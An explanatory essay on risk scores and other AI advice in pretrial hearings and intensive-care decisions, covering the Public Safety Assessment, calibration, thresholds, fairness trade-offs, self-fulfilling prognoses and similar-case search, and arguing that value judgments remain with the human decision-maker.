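# AI advice in medical and criminal justice decisions, and the responsibility of the human who decides

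## What an advisory system does and who makes the decision

An advisory system is software that gives information or a recommendation to a person who then makes the decision. Courts and hospitals both use such systems. Some estimate how likely a defendant is to face a new arrest, or how likely a patient is to die. Others find similar past cases, summarize a long file or recommend a course of action. The decision-maker is the person or group with the authority to decide and the duty to answer for the result. This is a judge or parole board in criminal justice and a doctor in a hospital, often together with a surrogate, who makes medical decisions for a patient who cannot. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk prediction in criminal courts, starts from the observation that a human makes the final decision there, with or without software. How much of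 the decision is left to the human is less clear and depends on what the software provides.

### Two decisions

When a man arrested for burglary first comes before a judge, the judge can release him until trial, release him on conditions such as regular check-ins, or keep him in jail. In some American courts, the judge has scores from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that the Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed in 2013. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, an initiative that supports courts using the tool, explains the scores in its guide *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment*. They represent the likelihood that the defendant will miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested for a violent offence. Fresno County's *Using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* describes them as an addition to the prosecutor's and defence's arguments and the person's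 circumstances, which the judge already weighs.

Nobody knows at the hearing whether the man will return to court or whether police will arrest him again in the meantime, but these are questions of fact that later events will answer if the judge releases him. The judge also has to decide what chance of a new crime would justify jailing someone whom no court has convicted. That is a question of value, which later events can't settle. Even a precise probability doesn't determine what to do about the risk. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) gives the example of a starving person left alone with someone else's sandwich, where the risk of theft is high and the sensible response is to give the person food.

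Upturn, a US non-profit that works on technology and justice, points out in its *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information* that a judge may detain someone only if no conditions of release could reasonably assure appearance in court or public safety. The judge therefore needs to know the risk that would remain with supervision and support in place, which the tools do not estimate. The judge must also decide how much assurance is reasonable, which is not a question of fact.

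Suppose paramedics revive a woman whose heart has stopped. On her third day in intensive care, she is still in a coma and on a ventilator, and her doctors and family must decide whether to continue treatment. Who makes the final decision depends on the country. Under the trial protocol in *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest*, the treating physicians decide, together with relatives or a legal representative where local law requires it.

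The factual questions are whether she will wake and in what condition, and specialists disagree about them more than a family might expect. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) had 38 experts review the cases of 1,431 patients who died in hospital after resuscitation, most of them after doctors withdrew life support. The experts estimated each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive had treatment continued. In 48% of the cases, they disagreed about whether that chance was even 1%.

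What kind of survival is worth the burdens of treatment is a question of value, and the patient, whose answer counts most, cannot speak. For patients with prolonged seizures, *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Status Epilepticus* ties the length of treatment to the surrogates' best estimate of what the patient would be willing to undergo. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) report in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* that at their German hospitals, when patients have similar prognoses, the decision to stop life-sustaining treatment depends mainly on the patient's known or presumed wishes, previous health and other illnesses.

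A moral decision is one that depends on questions of value, so two people could agree on every fact and probability in the case and still decide it differently. Both running examples are moral decisions in this sense.

Even a prediction involves a value judgment, because somebody has to define the outcome first. Elmer and colleagues counted a patient who left hospital conscious but dependent on others as a good outcome, reasoning that most such patients improve over the following months. Many cardiac arrest studies count the same condition, measured later, as a poor outcome. So when a family hears "80% chance of a poor outcome", the forecast already depends on somebody's view of what an acceptable life is.

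### From information to automatic decision

Software can supply anything from a lab result to the decision itself. The entries below illustrate the range for the two examples and do not describe existing systems.

| What the software supplies | At the first hearing | At the bedside |
|---|---|---|
| Raw information | The man's arrest record | The woman's brain scan |
| An estimate | "30% of people with this score had a new arrest before trial" | "40% of patients with this score died in hospital" |
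| A ranked list | Sets of release conditions, best fit first | Treatment plans, highest expected survival first |
| A recommendation | "Release with monthly check-ins" | "Continue for one week, then reassess" |
| A default | A release order takes effect at 5 p.m. unless the judge blocks it | A plan to scale back treatment starts tomorrow unless the doctor cancels it |
| An automatic decision | The jail frees or holds him on the score alone | The software changes the treatment itself |

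Advice includes estimates, ranked lists and recommendations. In each case, the software adds something that was not in the file, and nothing happens until a person acts. A default falls just outside advice because it takes effect unless a person stops it. Software that only shows information from the file is also giving a form of advice if it chooses which parts to show. For example, *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) models an algorithm that helps only by selecting which information people should use in their own predictions.

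Engineers have long used scales like this. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels running from full human control to full automation. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that such a list wrongly implies that every gain in automation reduces human control, when good design can offer a lot of both. The objection is fair, though a refinement in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) partly meets it by treating gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out as separate steps. A hospital can automate the analysis completely and leave the choice entirely to the doctor. The table above covers only how far the software is involved in the choice.

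The step from estimate to recommendation deserves the most attention because it involves value judgements that are easy to miss. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses separate symbols for the prediction, the recommended decision that someone derives from it, and the judge's actual decision. With the PSA, a grid called a matrix produces the recommendation by matching scores to levels of release. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* tells each jurisdiction to write its own matrix from local values, priorities and resources. It also says that no matrix should recommend detention, and advises against colouring the high-score cells orange or red, since most people succeed on release and the colours alarm judges needlessly. *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices*, a study of matrices from 29 Indiana counties, found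 that they gave the current charge more weight than the risk score. Two people with the same score can receive different recommendations because of local policy choices rather than statistics.

Hospitals sometimes deliberately separate the prognosis from the decision about treatment. In the trial protocol *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, an outside physician gives the prognosis for a comatose patient but makes no recommendation about withdrawing life support. *Prognosis Prediction in Adult Intensive Care* (Liberski, Czajka and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for intensive-care scores. None of the scores it reviews was designed to determine whether an individual patient should continue treatment, although that is what people most often want from them.

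It is unclear how much adding a recommendation to information changes what people do. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested decision support for resuscitations in emergency medicine. Clinicians made better decisions with information plus a recommendation than with no support, while information alone brought no significant improvement. But the two kinds of support did not differ significantly from each other, so the study cannot show that the recommendation itself made the difference.

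### A score that no one has ever departed from

Washington Courts' *Pretrial Risk Assessment Primer* (2019) expresses the usual position that pretrial risk assessment tools inform judicial discretion without replacing it, and that a tool's result should never lead to detention without a hearing. But if the judges of one county had followed such a tool in all of their last 5,000 hearings, it would be open to question whether the tool, though officially advisory, was still only giving advice.

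Judges can depart from a recommended action but not from a score alone, so somebody in this county must have attached an action to the score. Agreement with the recommendation doesn't prove that judges defer to it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* assumes that each judge has a default decision, the one they would reach unaided. When that default matches the recommendation, the judge agrees with it without being influenced. If the matrix recommends release for nearly everyone and the judges would have released nearly everyone anyway, a high rate of agreement is little evidence of deference.

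Still, 5,000 out of 5,000 is hard to explain that way. Judges see things that the score leaves out, such as the expressions of remorse and the gang tattoo that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention. Over thousands of hearings, some of those things ought to change a decision, so an unbroken record is strong evidence, though not proof, that judges aren't weighing them.

A better test than counting overrides is whether the judge could have decided against the recommendation and whether anything would have led them to. The judge must have the authority to override it, see the other evidence, have enough time to consider it, and face no penalty for overriding. If these conditions hold and some evidence would have changed the result, the score is advice, even if judges rarely override it. If the conditions don't hold, the county's decisions are automatic and the judge only signs them. The courts that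 researchers have studied are very different from this county. In the first randomised field trial of such a tool, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, judges followed the PSA's recommendation about 70% of the time.

### Four senses of responsibility

People want to know who is responsible, so it matters whether the judge or the software really decided. "Responsible" has at least four meanings.

- Causal responsibility belongs to anyone whose act or omission helped to bring the outcome about.
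- Moral responsibility belongs to a person whom others can fairly praise or blame for it, which depends roughly on what the person knew and could control.
- Professional responsibility is the set of duties that come with a role such as judge or doctor, and that colleagues or a licensing body can enforce.
- Legal responsibility is whatever the law attaches to the outcome, including liability, a duty to pay or accept a sanction for a harm.

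Causing harm, deserving blame for it and being legally liable for it often do not coincide. A doctor who stops treatment based on a careful prognosis that later turns out to be wrong is among the causes of the patient's death but may deserve no blame. A hospital may have to pay for an employee's mistake even though its managers did nothing wrong.

### Five kinds of advice

Advisory systems in courts and hospitals offer five main kinds of advice. They can estimate the likelihood of an outcome, such as a new arrest or death in hospital, as a number or a risk level. They can retrieve similar cases to show how earlier patients fared or how earlier judges ruled. They can summarize a record that is too long to read in the time available. They can predict what a patient who cannot speak would choose. They can also recommend an answer to the moral question itself.

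Moral advice is the least familiar kind. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) describes proposals for a "moral AI advisor" that would work out what a user's stated values imply in a situation, and a rival design that would only ask probing questions, as Socrates did. *Machine Medical Ethics* (van Rysewyk and Pontier, 2015) collects earlier work on machine support for doctors' ethical decisions. Odds, past cases and summaries mostly help with questions of fact. A predicted preference is a hybrid, because it is a factual claim about someone's values.

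Calculated odds are by far the oldest kind of advice and long predate machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data. *American Studies in the Prediction of Recidivism* describes a 1923 study in which S. B. Warner compared the records of 680 men to see which traits went with success on parole. Five years later, the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess built a score from 21 equally weighted factors for a commission that Illinois set up after a scandal over paroles for sale. Illinois prisons adopted the score in 1933, and no other state used such a tool until the 1960s. Stevenson and Cox trace the idea to eugenic criminologists, who hoped to sort reformable offenders from "born criminals", but they do not think this origin alone discredits today's tools. In medicine, the intensive-care score APACHE followed in 1981, based on 805 admissions. Its successor, APACHE II, is still widely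 used and uses only age, chronic illnesses and 12 routine measurements such as temperature and heart rate.

Most court tools are still actuarial scales, which add up points for a few recorded facts. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), for example, has nine factors with weights rounded to whole numbers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one real-world court or parole system built on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Liberski and colleagues see little evidence that machine-learning models are routinely used for decision support in intensive care.

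### Base rates, calibration and thresholds

For any risk score, the base rate is how often the predicted outcome occurs in the whole group. When the base rate is low, a tool can be "95% accurate" without being useful. If fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, for example, a tool that predicts "no" for everybody is right more than 95% of the time.

A score is well calibrated when its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so about one in ten people with a 10% score has the outcome. Liberski and colleagues consider calibration the property that matters when a doctor discusses a predicted mortality with a family, and add that most published validations of intensive-care scores do not report it. Even a perfectly calibrated score describes groups. If the woman in the coma has a 90% predicted mortality, about one in ten patients like her will live, but her doctor cannot tell from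 the score whether she will be one of them.

A threshold is the probability above which a score leads to a different recommendation or action. Wherever it lies, it produces two kinds of error. A false positive is a predicted outcome that would not have happened, and a false negative is an outcome that happened although nobody predicted it. Suppose a well-calibrated tool sorts 1,000 arrested people into three groups:

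- 500 with a 10% chance of a new arrest
- 300 with a 25% chance
- 200 with a 50% chance

If all 1,000 defendants were released, 225 would be arrested again, a base rate of 22.5%. With the threshold at 40%, the court jails the 200 people in the highest group, 100 of whom would not have been arrested again, and 125 of the people it releases are arrested. Lowering the threshold to 20% reduces the new arrests to 50 but raises the number of people jailed needlessly to 325. For each additional arrest it prevents, the court jails three more people who would not have been arrested. Whether that trade is worthwhile is the same question of value that the judge faces, and a county that writes a threshold into its matrix answers it in advance for every defendant.

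When doctors use tests to predict whether a coma patient will recover, a false positive is a patient who would have recovered despite test results that indicated a poor outcome. Goetze and colleagues could look for such patients because they followed 101 people who were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. Of the 29 who had the relevant test in the first week and were doing well a year later, five had lacked the pupil and corneal reflexes, a standard sign of a poor outlook. The researchers found no false positives among patients who had two or more bad signs within 14 days. Most hospitals cannot check their own decisions this way, because the patient dies once doctors withdraw life support, and the prediction then looks correct even if it was wrong. Similarly, a defendant jailed before trial cannot show that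 he would have come back to court.

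## Calculated odds of reoffending, survival and benefit

Staff can calculate risk scores for the man arrested for burglary before he enters the courtroom, because they need only criminal records and don't have to interview him. Multnomah County, Oregon, switched to the PSA in 2023 partly for this reason. Lovins and Magnuson (2026), in *Evidence to Move Forward*, explain that the county's previous tool required an interview, which limited how many people staff could assess.

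According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, the PSA's developers analysed about 750,000 past cases from roughly 300 American jurisdictions to find facts associated with each of the tool's three outcomes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the developers appear to have used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how much each fact changes the odds of an outcome. Whole-number points make scoring easier, but courts may no longer add them up by hand. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits this to avoid human error.

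### Scoring one defendant

Suppose the man is 28. He has a shoplifting charge pending and one earlier misdemeanour conviction, for which he did not go to jail. He also missed a hearing last year. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the points for each fact. A dash means the fact does not count towards that outcome.

| Fact | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
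|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 23 or older | – | 0 | – |
| Current charge not violent | – | – | 0 |
| Pending charge | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No felony conviction | – | 0 | – |
| No violent conviction | – | 0 | 0 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| No older missed hearing | 0 | – | – |
| No past sentence to jail or prison | – | 0 | – |
| **Total** | 4 of 7 | 5 of 13 | 2 of 7 |
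| **Reported result** | 4 on a scale of 1 to 6 | 4 on a scale of 1 to 6 | No violence flag |

A fixed table converts the totals into the reported results. For example, totals of three and four points for missed court dates both become a 4, because the developers found no discernible difference in court attendance between the two groups. The violence flag appears at four points.

The arithmetic is simple, but some inputs depend on each jurisdiction's choices. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) defines a violent offence as one in which a person causes or attempts physical injury by force, and has each jurisdiction keep its own list of violent offences. Multnomah County's list includes first-degree burglary. If the man's county also listed it and he faced that charge, he would get two more points in the last column and a violence flag for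 the same conduct.

Age is a crude input to the new-arrest total. Being 22 or younger adds two points, as many as a past prison sentence, and the manual counts age at the current arrest. If a 22-year-old man misses his first hearing and police arrest him after his 23rd birthday, he gains one point for the missed hearing but loses two for his age, so missing the hearing lowers his total by one point.

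The points are the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own release matrix. With two scores of 4, the man would get only the standard statutory conditions and court-date notices under the Superior Court of Calaveras County and Calaveras County Probation Department's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*. Under the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, he would get intensive supervision, with two meetings and two phone calls a month. There, a violence flag would move him up a level, to a detention hearing.

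Arizona's rule, in the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *PSA Decision Making Framework* (2015), added the two scores. The man's total of 8 put him in the strictest of three levels of conditional release. Adding the scores treats a one-step rise in the risk of a missed hearing as equal to a one-step rise in the risk of a new arrest, a value judgment that is easy to miss in the total.

Counties also have to write these rules before they know what the scores mean locally. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* suggests borrowing success rates from the places where developers built and tested the PSA, and adjusting the matrix later. The rates vary from place to place. In Multnomah County, 26% of released people with a new-arrest score of 4 were booked into jail on a new charge. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025)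 found a new arrest or charge for 28% of people with that score in New Mexico, and the Calaveras matrix implies 32%. The guide also warns that someone with no record who is charged with a first-degree violent offence will score very low. Many jurisdictions therefore add rules that raise the level for certain charges whatever the score.

### The threshold as a value judgment

The level of risk at which a court should restrict someone depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let the harm of a missed offence be 1 and the harm of a needless restriction be L. Assume for now that restriction always prevents the offence, and that restricting someone who would have offended does no harm.

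If p is the probability that the person will offend when released, then releasing them has an expected cost of p. Restricting them has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L, because the restriction is needless only if they would not have offended. The court should restrict when p > (1 − p) × L, which rearranges to:

p > L / (1 + L)

| How bad is a needless restriction? | L | Restrict above |
|---|---|---|
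| As bad as a missed offence | 1 | 50% |
| Three times as bad | 3 | 75% |
| A quarter as bad | 1/4 | 20% |

At a risk of 26% to 32%, the man stays free of restrictions under the first two views but is restricted under the third. L can't be determined from data, though more data about him might change p.

Even at the PSA's highest new-arrest score, 6, only 32% of released people in Multnomah County and 40% in New Mexico had a new arrest. Under the formula, a judge who thinks jailing someone needlessly is at least as bad as missing an offence would therefore jail nobody in either place based on this score. But these rates come from people whom judges released, some of them under supervision. Those kept in jail may have been riskier.

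The assumption that restriction always works is also optimistic. If it prevents only a share e of offences, the threshold rises to L / (L + e). With L = 1 and e = 1/2, it rises from 50% to 67%. This matters most for supervision, since the guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research reports that studies have generally failed to find that monitoring reduces arrests. If monitoring prevents no arrests, no risk score can justify using it for that purpose. Court-date reminders are easier to justify because they raise attendance by roughly 30% to 50% and place almost no burden on the defendant.

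L should be lower when the feared offence is an assault than when it is shoplifting, but the new-arrest score covers both. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) analysed preliminary data on 1,891 first hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. They concluded that the recommendations accompanying the PSA might be unnecessarily severe unless a county gives enough weight to preventing new crime.

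### How accurate the scores are

Researchers usually report accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. If four defendants are released and police later arrest the two who scored 5 and 3 but not the two who scored 4 and 2, there are four ways to pair an arrested person with an unarrested one. The arrested person has the higher score in three of those pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

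In *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (2021), Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools and judged the results typically "good to excellent". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the AUCs as 0.64 to 0.73. In *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (2022), Fazel, Burghart and colleagues found AUCs of 0.57 to 0.75 in larger studies by independent researchers. Small studies and studies by a tool's own developers tended to give higher figures.

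The recent PSA results are similar:

| AUC | Missed court date | New arrest | Violence flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multnomah County (7,077 people) | 0.633 | 0.658 | 0.524 |
| New Mexico (10,872 felony cases) | 0.713 | 0.678 | 0.584 |

Verbal labels for these numbers are not much help. An AUC of 0.62 is "acceptable" on the scale Lovins and Magnuson use and "poor" on the one Severson and colleagues use. Averages also hide lower AUCs for some groups. For people charged with felonies in Multnomah County, a group that usually includes people charged with burglary, the AUC for new arrests was only 0.592.

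A larger problem is that AUC measures only ranking. If a tool doubled every probability it gave, from 10% to 20% and from 30% to 60%, its AUC would stay the same but its forecasts would be badly wrong. Only a calibration check would reveal the error, and just two of the 36 studies that Fazel and colleagues reviewed reported one. Both concerned Static-99, a tool for people convicted of sexual offences. In the larger study, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment* describes an example of better practice, OxRec, whose developers published the full formula and tested its calibration.

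AUC also doesn't show how often a "high risk" label is right, as *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) points out. For rare outcomes, the label is mostly wrong. In New Mexico, 12.7% of people with a violence flag had a new violent arrest, compared with 4.7% of those without one. About seven in eight flagged people were therefore false positives. The flag was about 2.4 times as common among people who had a new violent arrest as among those who didn't. With a base rate near 6%, that ratio would have to be about 16 for the flag to be right even half the time. Multnomah County calculates the flag but does not show it to judges, which looks like the right decision given an AUC of 0.524.

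All these figures measure how well the tools predict arrests, not crimes. Police never hear of many offences, and they arrest some people who have done nothing. Studies also define arrests differently. The PSA's definition includes an arrest by written citation or summons, Multnomah County counted only new jail bookings, and New Mexico counted any new arrest or charge. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, its residents will have more arrests for the same behaviour, and a tool can predict those arrests accurately without measuring any difference in crime.

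### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

The best-known dispute over risk scores concerns COMPAS, a tool that Northpointe, now Equivant, sells to American courts. In 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica analysed the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend over the next two years, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

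Northpointe replied that a medium or high score was right about equally often for Black and white defendants. Among defendants with such a score, 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both sides had correct figures but used different measures of fairness, which conflict when groups reoffend at different rates.

For example, suppose a score has only two levels, a 60% and a 20% chance of a new arrest, and the court treats 60% as high risk. Suppose also that 50% of group A and 30% of group B will be arrested again. For the score to be calibrated in both groups, 750 of every 1,000 people in group A must be rated high risk, compared with 250 of every 1,000 in group B.

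| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 500 | 300 |
| At the 60% level | 750 | 250 |
| At the 60% level but not arrested again | 300 | 100 |
| Not arrested again, all levels | 500 | 700 |
| **False positive rate** | 300/500 = 60% | 100/700 = about 14% |
| **False negative rate** | 50/500 = 10% | 150/300 = 50% |

A 60% score means the same risk of reoffending in both groups. But among people who would not have reoffended, those in group A are four times as likely to be labelled high risk as those in group B. The court could lower group A's false positive rate to 14% by restricting only about 180 of the group's 750 people labelled high risk. It would then release about 570 people in group A who have the same 60% risk as people it restricts in group B.

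Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that this conflict is general. A score calibrated for both groups cannot also give them equal false positive and false negative rates unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Leaving race out of the formula doesn't avoid the problem. Neither COMPAS nor the PSA uses race, but both use age, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Black defendants in American data tend to be younger.

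So better engineering cannot settle the dispute, and someone has to choose between the two measures. Calibration matters to a judge who wants a 60% score to mean a 60% chance of reoffending, while the false positive rate matters to a defendant who would not have reoffended and wants the same chance of release as anybody else. Neither side can treat the base rates as a direct measure of crime, because they come from arrests. If police arrest members of group A more often for the same conduct, a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate the group's offending.

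How much the choice matters also depends on what a high score leads to. A fourfold gap between groups is a grave injustice if it means needless jailing, but matters little if it means needless text reminders. Multnomah County's judges use the PSA to set how closely to monitor the people they release, not to decide who stays in jail, so each false positive does less harm in either group.

Evidence on how the PSA performs by race is incomplete. In Multnomah County, the AUC for new arrests was 0.646 for white, 0.627 for Black and 0.677 for Hispanic people. In New Mexico, race was missing from 65% of the records, so Severson and colleagues could not test for racial differences.

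### Survival and benefit in medicine

Hospital scores work in much the same way. For the intensive-care score APACHE II, staff add up points, using the worst value of each measurement from the first 24 hours. The equation that its developers published in 1985 then turns the points into a risk of dying in hospital. For a patient admitted after a cardiac arrest, it is:

log-odds of death = −3.517 + 0.146 × score + 0.393

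If the woman in the coma scored 30 on her first day, the log-odds of death are 1.256, which means odds of about 3.5 to 1, or a 78% risk. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 1.16. The estimate is based on how patients like her fared in the American hospitals that supplied the data some 45 years ago, and it does not include anything her doctors have learned on her second and third days.

Such numbers become most contentious when doctors consider treatment futile. In *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) distinguish several meanings of "futile". Doctors may mean that the chance of benefit is too low, or that the patient's life afterwards would be too poor. Sometimes they tell a family that treatment is futile when the real reason is that it costs too much. A mortality score bears directly only on the chance of benefit, and someone must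 still decide how low is too low. Prince and colleagues call cut-offs such as 1% or 0.1% arbitrary, because a patient may reasonably want a very small chance when the alternative is certain death.

The reasoning behind the court threshold applies here too. If survival is worth V to the patient and the burden of further treatment is B, treatment is worth continuing when the chance of survival exceeds B/V. A patient who values survival at 100 times the burden should continue if the chance is above 1%, and one who values it at 20 times the burden should continue only if it is above 5%. Predictions may not be accurate enough to apply a cut-off as low as 1%. Experts in the study by Elmer and colleagues disagreed about that level in nearly half the cases.

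When donated organs are scarce, allocating them means weighing one patient's benefit against another's. In 2018 the UK's transplant service introduced a Transplant Benefit Score for allocating livers from brain-dead donors. When a liver becomes available, software estimates how much of the next five years each waiting patient would live through with that liver and without it, and calculates the benefit as the difference.

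Suppose Ann would live half a year without the transplant and four years with it, while Ben would live two and a half years without it and four and a half with it. Ann gains 3.5 years and Ben gains 2, so Ann ranks higher by benefit. A rule that favoured the longest survival after surgery would choose Ben.

The five-year limit is a moral choice as well as a statistical one. If a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old are both certain to survive five years with a new liver, they get equal credit, though the younger patient might live another 40 years. There are defensible reasons for the limit, including that longer forecasts are less reliable and that counting decades would push older patients down the list. But a patient who sees only the final ranking can't tell that anyone made this choice.

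### Predictions that make themselves true

A wrong prognosis can look right in a hospital's records if doctors act on it by withdrawing life support, because the patient then dies. Suppose a score gives 100 coma patients a 90% risk of death, when only 70 of them would die if doctors kept treating them all. The doctors trust the score and withdraw life support from 80 patients, who all die. Of the 20 who continue treatment, six survive (30%). The hospital therefore records 94 deaths out of 100. Anyone who checks the score against these records will conclude that 90% was, if anything, slightly too low, and won't see that 24 of the patients who died would have survived with continued treatment.

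If developers then retrain the model on these records, it will give similar patients a 94% risk of death. Doctors might then withdraw treatment from 90 of the next 100. Even if the patients' real prospects haven't changed, 97 will die, and the next version will predict an even higher risk. Prince and colleagues identify this as a danger of using AI in futility decisions, because the outcomes a system learns from also reflect the effects of earlier predictions.

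More records of the same kind won't fix the error. Researchers need records of patients whose doctors kept treating them despite a bad prognosis, which is why the small German group that Goetze and colleagues followed is valuable. Developers can also leave out patients who died after doctors withdrew treatment, but the remaining patients are then a selected group, probably those whose doctors saw some reason for hope.

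In court, the distortion is usually in the opposite direction. A defendant in jail cannot commit a burglary or choose to miss a court date, so counting him as a success would make a high score look too pessimistic. Severson and colleagues avoided this by excluding people who stayed in custody throughout their case, which leaves those people's risk unknown.

### Judging one person by a group

The man's scores are based on what other people with similar records did, and he might fairly object that he is not those people. Lovins and Magnuson accept part of this objection, writing that the PSA does not give "an actual probability of a single person's likelihood" of missing court or being arrested.

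The usual reply is that all prediction rests on past cases. A judge who thinks a man with a pending charge is likely to get into trouble again is also drawing on other defendants. The judge's sample is smaller and unrecorded, and the most memorable cases probably count for too much. A doctor's sense that a patient "won't make it" also comes from earlier patients. If the judge refuses to look at the score, the man is still compared with a group, but it is a different group and the comparison is harder to inspect.

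This reply is right about prediction, but it doesn't settle which group to use. The man belongs to many groups with different rates. In Multnomah County, about 35% of people with his score for missed court dates missed one. The rate was 33% for men and 43% for women. Adding sex to the formula would make it more accurate there, but would also mean treating a man and a woman with identical records differently. A judge can sometimes narrow the group further with facts that the PSA leaves out, such as a new job or the reason for last year's missed hearing. This is a good argument for letting the judge depart from the score, but only if such facts predict behaviour.

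The objection also has a moral version, which better statistics cannot resolve. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom 501 got in without paying. If the organisers sue one spectator at random, the odds are slightly better than even that this person owes them money. Most people still think a court would be unjust to order payment, because none of the evidence concerns what this person did. The objection seems even stronger when the odds concern something the defendant hasn't yet done and could choose not to do.

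Defenders of risk scores can answer that pretrial detention is meant to prevent harm, not to punish, and that societies sometimes restrict people on the basis of group odds, as in a quarantine. The comparison is limited because quarantine is normally short and carries no suggestion of guilt, and an infected person cannot choose not to be contagious. A court that relies on the comparison should accept similar limits by restricting only high-risk defendants, keeping the restriction brief and mild, and giving each defendant a real chance to show that he differs from the group.

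The moral objection is much weaker in the medical case. The woman's prognosis is also based on other patients, but its proper use is to help her family and doctors choose what is best for her, whereas the man's odds are a reason to restrict him for other people's benefit. Being compared with other patients harms her only if the forecast is wrong or someone else's view of an acceptable life determines her treatment.

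## Similar past cases

Unlike a risk score, a search for similar past cases shows a judge some of the people the advice is based on and what happened to them. In a hospital, the search shows how earlier patients fared, but in a court it mostly shows what sentences earlier judges imposed. Those sentences are decisions, so the advice already contains those judges' value judgments.

### How a search finds similar cases

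Suppose the man arrested for burglary later pleads guilty, and the judge who must sentence him looks for comparable cases. The simplest kind of search describes every case by a few features and calculates a distance between cases. One common formula takes the difference on each feature, multiplies it by a weight for that feature's importance, and adds up the results:

distance = w₁ × |difference in feature 1| + w₂ × |difference in feature 2| + …

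The software then shows the cases with the smallest distances and their outcomes.

The man has one previous conviction, took goods worth $2,000, and broke in while a family was at home. The table compares his case with six invented ones. Value is in thousands of dollars, and "someone home" is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Past case | Previous convictions | Value taken | Someone home | Sentence | Distance, all weights 1 | Distance, "someone home" weighted 4 |
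|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $2,000 | No | 6 months | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | $3,000 | No | 8 months | 2 | 5 |
| C | 2 | $2,000 | No | 10 months | 2 | 5 |
| D | 3 | $3,000 | Yes | 24 months | 3 | 3 |
| E | 2 | $4,000 | Yes | 20 months | 3 | 3 |
| F | 1 | $5,000 | Yes | 18 months | 3 | 3 |

With equal weights, the three nearest cases are A, B and C, and the judge sees a range of 6 to 10 months. If the developers raise the weight on "someone home" to 4, the nearest cases are D, E and F, and the range becomes 18 to 24 months, even though the law, the man and the past cases are the same.

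Even the units affect how much each factor counts. If someone enters the value in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, a $1,000 difference counts as much as a difference of 1,000 convictions. The number of cases on the screen matters too, since showing all six would give a range of 6 to 24 months.

Newer systems can compare the text of case files. A language model converts each file into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with related content have similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists a and b:

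similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 0.96, where 1 means that the lists point in exactly the same direction. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and usually no single number stands for a fact such as whether someone was home during a burglary. Nobody has set a weight for that fact, so nobody can easily look up or dispute how much it counts. Two burglaries may come out as similar partly because officers at the same police station wrote both reports. A judge who reads the retrieved cases can notice this, but can't see a better match that the search ranked too low to display.

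### What courts have built

Scotland's senior judges started the Sentencing Information System, one of the most carefully designed systems of its kind, in 1993. Tata, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Unwarranted Disparities in Sentencing in Scotland*, explain that the judges wanted to show they could pursue consistency themselves, and so prevent the more intrusive rules that ministers were proposing. Any High Court judge could consult the system or ignore it.

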